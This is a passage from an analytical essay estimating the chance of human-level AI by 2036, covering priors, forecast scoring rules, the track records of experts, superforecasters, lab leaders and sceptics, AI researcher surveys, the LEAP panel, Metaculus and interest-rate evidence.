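| 1 in 50 | 8% | 12% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2% |

The table includes the year 2000 because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then. Someone who thinks AGI was hopeless before that can reasonably ignore the earlier failures.

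In 2021, Davidson estimated the chance that AGI would arrive in the 16 years to the end of 2036. His central figures were 4% using calendar years, 8% using research effort and 15% using computing power. He then combined the three, allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and got 8%, with a range of 1% to 18% for other choices he found plausible. He calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

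The figure for computing power depends heavily on forecasts of spending. By 2020 the largest training run had cost about $4.6 million. Davidson considered two scenarios, in which the largest run by 2036 would cost either $100 million or $100 billion. Anyone using this unit today would do better to replace those guesses with what developers have since spent.

### Is the answer arbitrary?

Critics can fairly object that the answer depends on choices nobody can check. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, argues that there was no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and calls the method useless. One could also argue for starting in 5000 BC, because people have been trying to save themselves work since farming began. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, that start date cuts Davidson's calendar-year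 estimate from 4.2% to 0.22%.

He replies that a year in the Bronze Age should count less than a year in the computer age. When he weights each year by the technological progress made in it, the thousands of years before 1956 count as 139 trials, and the estimate rises back to 3.1%. As for the first trial, he uses the formula to spread probability over the total effort AGI might need, with a long tail in case it needs a great deal. He doesn't claim that research consists of separate attempts with a fixed chance of success. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and their yearly chances after about fifty years of research were within a factor of about two of his own.

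That reply answers the complaint about trials, but a deeper problem is that counting years, researchers or computing power doesn't measure what the research has achieved. Two fields with the same history of effort would get the same probability, even if one had produced machines that could barely play draughts and the other had produced machines that did most office work. Davidson deliberately leaves out evidence of such achievements, and accepts that some people will consider it the most important evidence they have.

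Even so, the method rules out some popular arguments. Seventy years of failure, for example, do not by themselves make success in the next ten almost impossible. With a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000, those seventy years lower the ten-year probability only from 0.99% to 0.93%, so nearly all the doubt was already there in 1956. Anyone who gives 1% because of past failure must explain why AGI looked likely to take many centuries from the start. None of the versions in Davidson's main results gives more than 28%, even for the longer period from 2021 to 2036. A person who says 50% for the next ten years therefore needs strong evidence from AI systems or the companies that build them.

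### A starting range for 2036

For the running question, the forecaster starts with a range of 1% to 12% and a working figure of 5%. The low end comes from a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000, counted in calendar years. The high end comes from Laplace's rule, and a first-year chance of 1 in 50 gives the same figure if she starts counting in 2000. The 5% comes from Davidson's central first-year chance, counted in research effort, and is close to his own 4.6%.

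LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet than Davidson's because it allows a system to cost up to five times as much as a person, but harder because the system must be on sale. Davidson admits that his comparisons are too coarse to pick up such small differences, so she makes no adjustment for them.

The 5% estimate uses no evidence about what AI can do. In 2021, Davidson thought this made his estimates too high for the next few years, because the best systems were far less capable than AGI. Systems in late 2026 can do far more, so his estimates may now be too low.

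## Checking forecasters' records

The forecaster can check how well experts, crowds and public figures did on questions that now have answers before she changes her starting figure of 5% based on their opinions about where today's AI is heading.

### Two ways to score a forecast

With *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome (1 or 0), the formula for the Brier score is:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

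The other common rule, the logarithmic score or log loss, depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log loss = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Here too, lower is better. Someone who always says 50% gets a log loss of 0.69, against a Brier score of 0.25.

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters in 2022 had given this a 2.3% chance and experts had given it 8.6%. Superforecasters are people with a proven forecasting record, mostly on political and economic questions.

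| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Brier score | (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 | (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 |
| Log loss | −ln 0.023 = 3.77 | −ln 0.086 = 2.45 |
| Brier score if AI had failed | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
| Log loss if AI had failed | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Both groups scored far worse than a 50% forecast would have. Their Brier scores look close because a Brier score can't exceed 1. A forecast of 0.1% would have had a Brier score of 0.998, hardly worse than the superforecasters' 0.955, but a log loss of 6.9 instead of their 3.77. A forecast of exactly zero gets an infinite log loss if the event happens. Log loss therefore reveals more about forecasters who give human-level AI a very small chance, though one rash forecast can ruin an otherwise good average.

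Under either rule, honesty pays. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but states *p*. The Brier score she should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if she states what she believes. Counting hits and misses doesn't give her this reason to state what she believes. A person who is 60% sure loses nothing by claiming to be certain, because both claims count the same.

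### Why one Olympiad proves little

The experts gave the gold medal an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so the result favours the experts by nearly four to one. It doesn't show that either group was badly calibrated, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about one time in 43.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that it takes many questions to tell a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%. For a rough estimate, suppose that events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, and that one forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. The second forecaster gets the better score 30% of the time on a single question and 35% of the time over ten questions. It takes about 230 questions to give the first forecaster a 95% chance of getting the better score.

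Those questions also have to be independent, and questions about AI rarely are. If language models do better than expected on mathematics exams, they will probably do better than expected on law exams too, so ten such results may provide little more information than two or three.

A score also needs something to compare it with. Bosse and colleagues had AI systems forecast 1,499 questions drawn mostly from the news, and about 71% of the answers were "no". Anyone who had said 29% every time would have scored about 0.21. A score of 0.20 would therefore have shown little skill, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, which is a real accomplishment.

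### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025.

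Four of those answers concerned what AI could do. Besides the Olympiad, there were three benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems:

| Test | Superforecasters' probability for the actual result | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
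| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off each time. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But a single misjudgement about how fast language models would improve after 2022 could explain all four. In that case, the evidence favours the experts by closer to 3 to 1, the ratio from a typical single question.

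The experts had no such advantage across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both experts and superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

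So perhaps the experts simply expect technology in their own field to move quickly, and in AI it did. Two fields are too few to establish this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the experts' lead on AI as proof of deeper insight.

Individual superforecasters and experts easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they beat neither of two simple rules. One rule predicts that nothing will change, and the other that the current trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the "no change" rule but not the trend rule.

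The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-run accuracy therefore didn't show whose views about the rest of the century deserve more trust, which the organisers had also hoped to learn.

That result is less conclusive than it sounds, because with only 38 questions, luck accounts for much of the difference between participants' scores and hides any real connection with their other beliefs. The tournament gives no grounds for trusting accurate participants more on long-run questions, but better data might. The next batch of questions comes due in 2030.

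### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A later test covered a single year. In late 2024 the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 answered. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, analysed the results with the organisers. The respondents mostly came through the website's newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a representative sample. Half expected HLMI, the demanding standard used in the big researcher surveys, by 2030. If people who expect HLMI early habitually overestimate AI, their forecasts for 2025 should have been too high.

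| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
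| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except on Cybench. Some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model soon after the survey opened, which raised the best scores to about 72% on SWE-bench and about 24% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI found that people who explained their Cybench forecasts often ignored the existing trend, and many expected companies not to publish results that made their models look dangerous.

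Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the organisers' starting figure was out of date. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. But respondents commonly assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the outcome.

Respondents to the survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65% for the models' ability to act on their own. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill with much confidence.

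People who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, came third. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she graded her own answers and found that her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark, while her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low. She then published forecasts for 2026, including one for the time horizon measured by METR, a group that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. The record in January 2026 was 4 hours 49 minutes, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours.

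In February, METR estimated that a new model had reached about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, called her software forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model.

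Quick, public revision like Cotra's is a good sign in a forecaster, but it makes grading harder. The fair method is to score each version for the period when it was her current forecast. Scoring only the February forecast would reward her for news that arrived after January, and scoring only the January forecast would ignore her correction.

The LEAP panel seems to have erred in the same direction. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the longest time horizon by the end of the year, this time at an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes, so most of the progress expected by December had already happened. LEAP began only in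 the summer of 2025, and this one result is weaker evidence than the tournament's broader record.

### Grading a whole scenario

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors went beyond single questions with *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. It includes figures that anyone can check later. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they express the result as a pace relative to the scenario. If the scenario allows six months for a gain that actually takes twelve, the pace is 50%.

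Their overall figure for 2025 was about 65%, and they judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on schedule. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench reached 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%.

The 65% depends on how one averages. The authors grouped their predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors prefer categories because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which would otherwise dominate. That is a sensible reason, but the choice matters. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At a pace of 65%, this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would begin about seven months sooner. (With their AI Futures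 Model, which allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors got mid-2028 to mid-2030.)

It isn't always clear what the forecasters predicted, either. Progress in METR's time horizons was 104% as fast as in a typical run of their original model, but only 66% as fast as in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

Assessments vary by grader and date. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* put reality only about a month behind the scenario. Later in 2026, Kokotajlo's group raised its estimate to roughly 70% to 90%.

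Any of these figures is a respectable result for such a detailed story. But the part of the scenario that can be checked so far mostly continues trends that already existed when it was written. Its boldest claim, that AI will speed up AI research enough to produce superintelligence within a year, is still untested. The pace of progress so far is a good guide to the timing of later events only if later progress follows a similar pattern.

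### Lab leaders and loud predictions

Public figures rarely attach probabilities to their predictions, so critics count hits and misses instead. One online scoreboard, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), listed 11 forecasts in September 2026. Five had reached their deadlines, and its operators counted one of those as a hit. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a forecast by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by then.

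Musk's miss is hard to dispute. GPT-5, one of the leading models of 2025, scored 57% on the scale by Hendrycks and colleagues, where 100% represents a well-educated adult. Amodei's forecast is harder to judge, because "90% of code" could mean all the code in the world or the code at companies like his own, and AI's share of the two can differ greatly.

OpenAI's Sam Altman forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the operators count that forecast as a miss too. But the AI Futures Project graded a similar prediction in *AI 2027*, that AIs would function "more like employees" in 2025, as fairly accurate, citing the rapid growth of Anthropic's coding agent. The two teams were judging much the same year but differed over how much an agent must do to count as a worker.

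Graders sometimes test a different claim from the one the forecaster made. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The AI Forecast Ledger rates this a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The rise shows that Hinton's advice was bad, but testing his prediction would require comparing how accurately software and radiologists could read scans by 2021.

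Even the one hit, credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky for Olympiad gold by 2025, is odd. In a public disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, put the chance at at least 16%, and Christiano put it at 8%. Yudkowsky did better, with a log loss of 1.83 at 16% compared with Christiano's 2.53, but giving something a 16% chance is not predicting that it will happen.

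The operators say they log the "loudest" predictions. These tend to be bold, and bold predictions usually fail, so a hit rate of one in five is weak evidence of how accurate AI researchers generally are. The State of AI Report team, which chooses its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Nobody has measured how difficult either set of predictions was, so these rates don't show that the team is more than twice as good as the lab leaders. The AI Prophecy Index (2025) covers three people, Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Cotra, all known for taking very rapid progress seriously. It includes no prominent sceptic, so readers can't use it to compare the two camps.

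Two of DeepMind's founders have forecast AGI by dates that have not yet passed. Demis Hassabis earlier forecast AGI in five to ten years, according to the AI Forecast Ledger, and in 2026 he was saying 2028 or 2029. Shane Legg's forecast has hardly changed. At the end of 2011 he said it was centred on 2028, and in 2023 he still gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

Legg has kept his forecast steady, which implies that progress has roughly matched what he expected, and that is to his credit. But he may have reached the right date for the wrong reasons, or interpreted the news to fit a date he had already announced. He gave only even odds of human-level AI by 2028, so whether it arrives by then won't settle how good his forecast was.

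### The sceptics' records

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept the most thorough record of any well-known sceptic. On 1 January 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they have held up well and that he was, if anything, "a little too optimistic". For example, some readers called him a pessimist for saying that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, but their share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

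He also admits mistakes. He says he was too optimistic in expecting companies to be selling conversational AI with long-term memory by 2025, and he failed to foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket. In 2018 he nearly predicted that the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200, but he dropped the prediction because he knew too little about the subject. Nobody would have known about it if he hadn't said so, and every forecaster's public record leaves out abandoned predictions like this one.

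Most of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so Brooks is right even if it happens fifty years later or never. The lab leaders instead predict that AI will do something by a given year, which is false if the year ends without it. Most dramatic events don't happen by any particular deadline, so this difference favours Brooks over Musk, whichever of them understands AI better. A fair test would compare Brooks's record with that of always predicting no change, which also does well on such questions. It would also need probabilities, because "no earlier than 2028" could mean a 1% chance of an earlier date or a 20% chance.

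One AI prediction did have both a start and an end date. Brooks expected a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models, which became famous in 2023, as a success. He openly says he had no idea it would be language models. But language models are a form of deep learning, so a strict grader could mark the prediction wrong.

By August 2026, Brooks had judged seven more of his predictions correct before their dates arrived, some of them 18 months early (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026). One was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 large American cities before 2028. He made that prediction easier to prove wrong by counting taxis that remote staff can assist, and the early verdict still looks safe. Elsewhere he uses a stricter reading that helps him, reserving the right to call a prediction accurate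 even when a company has delivered something that looks like the promised technology, if it still needs people behind the scenes. That reading is defensible, because hidden human labour is a real difference. But Brooks writes, interprets and grades the predictions himself, as Kokotajlo's group does with *AI 2027*.

His record has limited bearing on the running question. Most of his successful predictions concern machines that move through the physical world and the companies that sell them, while LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work. His predictions closest to human-level AI are still open, and they too are mostly about robots. He expects no robot with the intelligence and attentiveness of a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050.

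Gary Marcus has bet the policy researcher Miles Brundage that by the end of 2027 AI will not be able to do eight or more of ten hard tasks, such as making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage gives $20,000 if he does. At those odds, Marcus should accept the bet if he thinks AI has less than a 91% chance of success (20,000 ÷ 22,000), and Brundage should accept only if he thinks the chance is higher. The bet therefore shows that Brundage was very confident, but a person with only mild doubts could have taken Marcus's side. A win for Marcus would be poor evidence for any stronger claim, such as that human-level AI is decades away.

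### What a good record is worth for 2036

Someone who has forecast benchmark scores well for several years, with probabilities, and has published the misses deserves more trust than a stranger about next year's scores, but that trust shouldn't extend to the date of AGI. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects AGI fairly soon, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, has argued that it will take decades. Epoch AI uses them to illustrate that people can expect similar progress on benchmarks and still disagree about how much it matters. If both forecast the scores perfectly for the next five years, their equally good records wouldn't help anyone judge which of them is right about AGI.

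Even a clear difference in past accuracy may change a long-run forecast only slightly. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Weighting the groups equally gives 5%. If the forecaster gives the experts three times as much weight because they did better on the four AI tests, she gets 7%. If she treats the tests as independent and weights the experts by the full 65 to 1, she gets 8.9%. Favoring the experts in this way assumes that skill at forecasting test scores carries over to forecasting AGI, and the tournament provided no evidence that it does.

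The direction of past errors may be more useful than the ranking of forecasters. People have repeatedly underestimated AI's test results and revenue, even when they expected AGI early. Those who predicted human-level AI or sweeping changes at work by a given year have mostly been too early. Both can be true because a system can improve very quickly at what tests measure and still fall short in some part of almost every job. For the running question, these patterns suggest raising the very low AGI probabilities that superforecasters gave in 2022 and assuming later dates than lab leaders announce. They don't show how large either adjustment should be, so the forecaster keeps her working figure at 5% until she has examined what the surveys and crowds now predict.

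## Weighing expert surveys and crowd forecasts

Thousands of people have said when they expect AI to match human workers, and their answers imply anything from under 10% to about a 75% chance that it will happen by the end of 2036. But they were not all answering the same question, and some answered three years ago. Before the forecaster changes her 5% estimate based on any of these answers, she needs to know who replied, what they know about the subject, how old their answers are, and whether they gain anything by being right.

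### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey and compares it with the two before it. The latest survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The table shows the years by which the researchers' combined forecasts reach a 50% probability.

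| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (full automation of labour) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone adopts them. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 replied, or 15%. In 2024, it sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of those replies after removing the ones from people it had invited by mistake.

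Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Yet in 2023 the surveyed researchers put full automation 69 years after HLMI, and in 2024 they put it 56 years after. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Also, people who got the full-automation question had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about such an occupation first may well lead people to give a later date than thinking only about "tasks".

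The forecasts also depended on whether researchers gave years or probabilities. A random half of them gave the years in which they thought the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years, and the second group's after 34. Because the split was random, there is no reason to think that either group knew more.

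*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from 2023, which show how a forecast for 2036 depends on whether researchers gave years or probabilities. Among those who gave years, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. Among those who gave probabilities, the medians were 10% within 10 years and 30% within 20. Straight lines between these points give about 32% by the end of 2036 for the first group and 16% for the second.

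Across all respondents, the HLMI forecast passes 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047, reaching about 30% at the end of 2036. The full-automation forecast doesn't reach 10% until 2037. Adamczewski found that writers quote the HLMI date far more often, and he recommends merging the two questions. His merged forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048 and a 50% chance by 2073. These dates are later partly because he used the median researcher's probability instead of the mean, a choice he says he has very little confidence in. The merged figures also don't show how much the researchers disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

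The response rate was 15%, so enthusiasts may have been more likely than sceptics to reply. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers tried to limit this bias by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and by paying people to take part. Of those who answered one question, 95% reached the end. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier than others but were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to reply, which would, if anything, make the survey's forecasts later. The 2024 survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these venues.

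Surveying only AI researchers introduces a bias, however careful the invitation is. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field.

Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. That makes it less likely that enthusiasts dominated the survey, but it also means that most of the answers are quick guesses by people who know the technology but have not studied the question. The organisers paid them for replying, with no bonus for accuracy.

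The answers are also old. The HLMI date moved 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's launch, so researchers might well give a different date now than they did in December 2024. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so about two thirds expected AGI to exist by about 2031. But the sample is small, and the poll set a lower bar, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

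### The LEAP panel

More than half of LEAP's experts work outside the technical side of AI. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025 were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. As a group, they probably know more about jobs and regulation than AI Impacts' respondents do, and less about how the models work.

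Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The experts gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, with a median year of 2050. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, they gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

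Multiplying gives a rough chance of AGI by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, or 20%. This is only approximate, because the 80% and the 25% are middle answers to separate questions and may come from different people. Three invented panellists show the problem:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2039, if before 2100 | Chance by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 99% | 10% | 9.9% |
| Ben | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Chloe | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
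| Median | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |

The first two medians multiply to 20%, but the median of the panellists' own chances is 12.5% and the mean is 23.5%.

The forecaster converts the estimate for 2039 into one for the end of 2036 by assuming that the yearly chance rises gently over the period. This gives about 15%.

The quartiles of 2039 and 2065 probably understate the range of the panel's views, because they seem to describe a typical expert's uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all their questions, experts' own uncertainty explains only about half of the variation in forecasts, and disagreement between experts explains the rest. A minority who expect AGI very soon would raise the mean chance for 2036 but barely move the median. Adamczewski likewise found that the mean gave higher chances than the median for the early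 years in the researcher survey.

### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panellists what they will agree on later so that it can score them. Its 2025 survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each description as the best match. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. This format led to a mistake in the institute's report, which presented the predicted share of panellists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

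titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows why the two numbers differ. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 16% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share choosing "rapid" is 0.16 × 90% + 0.84 × 10%, or about 23%. A colleague who expects the panel to be unanimous and right would give the same forecast only if he put the chance of rapid progress at 23%. Other panellists may have misread the question and stated their own probability, as one superforecaster admitted doing. Readers therefore can't work out from the published figure what the experts believed.

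The institute corrected its wording but defended the question. People may disagree in 2030 about which description came true, but the institute can still count the votes and reward accuracy. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, added that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal considers these fair points, but would also ask the experts directly for their own probabilities.

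A commenter on the post objected that even the "slow" description includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, which the commenter thinks is ambitious for 2030. Panellists may have taken this description as the least that could happen and shifted all their answers upwards.

The AGI question is less vulnerable to this confusion because experts estimate the probability that a majority will agree, not a share of the votes. But the 80% still combines experts' beliefs about AI with their beliefs about the panel. Scoring can't help much either, because the question may stay open until 2100 and few people will take extra care today for a reward that far away.

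### Metaculus and other volunteers

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and revise their dates at any time, so its figures are the most recent. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives the Metaculus median date for the first general AI system as 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025. Grace and colleagues give 2039 for 2023. By the second half of 2026, the Metaculus median was November 2030, so the expected wait had shrunk from 33 years to about four in less than five years.

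Forecasts of when AI will reach human level have moved earlier over the long run, but not steadily. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasts that well-known forecasters, company heads and Metaculus users made at different times. Metaculus users and several of the others moved their dates later during 2025, while everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. As FutureSearch points out, a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she can, she already has a reason to revise now. The long-run trend is therefore a poor reason to guess that the crowd will soon say 2028.

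The crowd puts a quarter of its probability after October 2036, so it gives about a 75% chance that AI will pass Metaculus's four tests by the end of that year. The forecaster can't use that figure as an answer to her own question because those tests differ from LEAP's definition.

Metaculus users also choose to take part, and many belong to online communities where people expect AGI soon. Such self-selection can affect forecasts considerably. The AI Digest survey also relied on volunteers, and its median date for HLMI was 2030, while AI Impacts' researchers, who answered at about the same time, said 2042. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, because AI Digest's definition covered only cognitive tasks, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, while AI Impacts' covered physical ones too.

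Volunteers who expect AGI early may still be right. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and he says his own forecasts were also too slow.

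### What interest rates could reveal

Investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money when they are wrong. If they expected AGI soon, long-term interest rates should be higher, whether they thought it would go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer in fifteen years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save.

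Economists describe this with a rule named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth in consumption

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1% a year, γ of 1.5 and growth of 1.5% a year, the rate is 3.25%. If investors were certain that AGI would arrive in ten years and raise growth to 10% a year from then on, they would want about 11.75% a year on a thirty-year bond. If they gave this a 70% chance, they would want about 6.7%. If they gave it a 15% chance, they would want only about 3.7%, because they value the bond mainly for the case in which AGI doesn't come and they still need the money.

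On these assumptions, low interest rates would be evidence against a 70% chance, but they would be little help in distinguishing a 15% chance from zero, because a change in government borrowing could easily shift rates by half a percentage point.

Investors could also expect AGI without driving interest rates up. If its profits went to a few owners, most savers wouldn't expect to get richer, and workers who feared for their jobs might save more. An investor who thinks the market is wrong may have to hold a losing bet for years, so few will try to correct it. Share prices are no easier to interpret, since they depend on which companies will profit from AI as well as on when it reaches human level. For these reasons, the forecaster doesn't take an estimate from the markets.

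### Combining the forecasts

The remaining sources give these rough chances, each for its own event:

| Who answered | Event | Date of answers | Reward for accuracy | Chance by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | machines can do every task | October 2023 | none | about 30% |
| Published AI researchers | machines can do every job | October 2023 | none | just under 10% |
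| LEAP's experts | most panellists agree that AGI exists | April and May 2026 | scoring, but perhaps decades away | about 15% |
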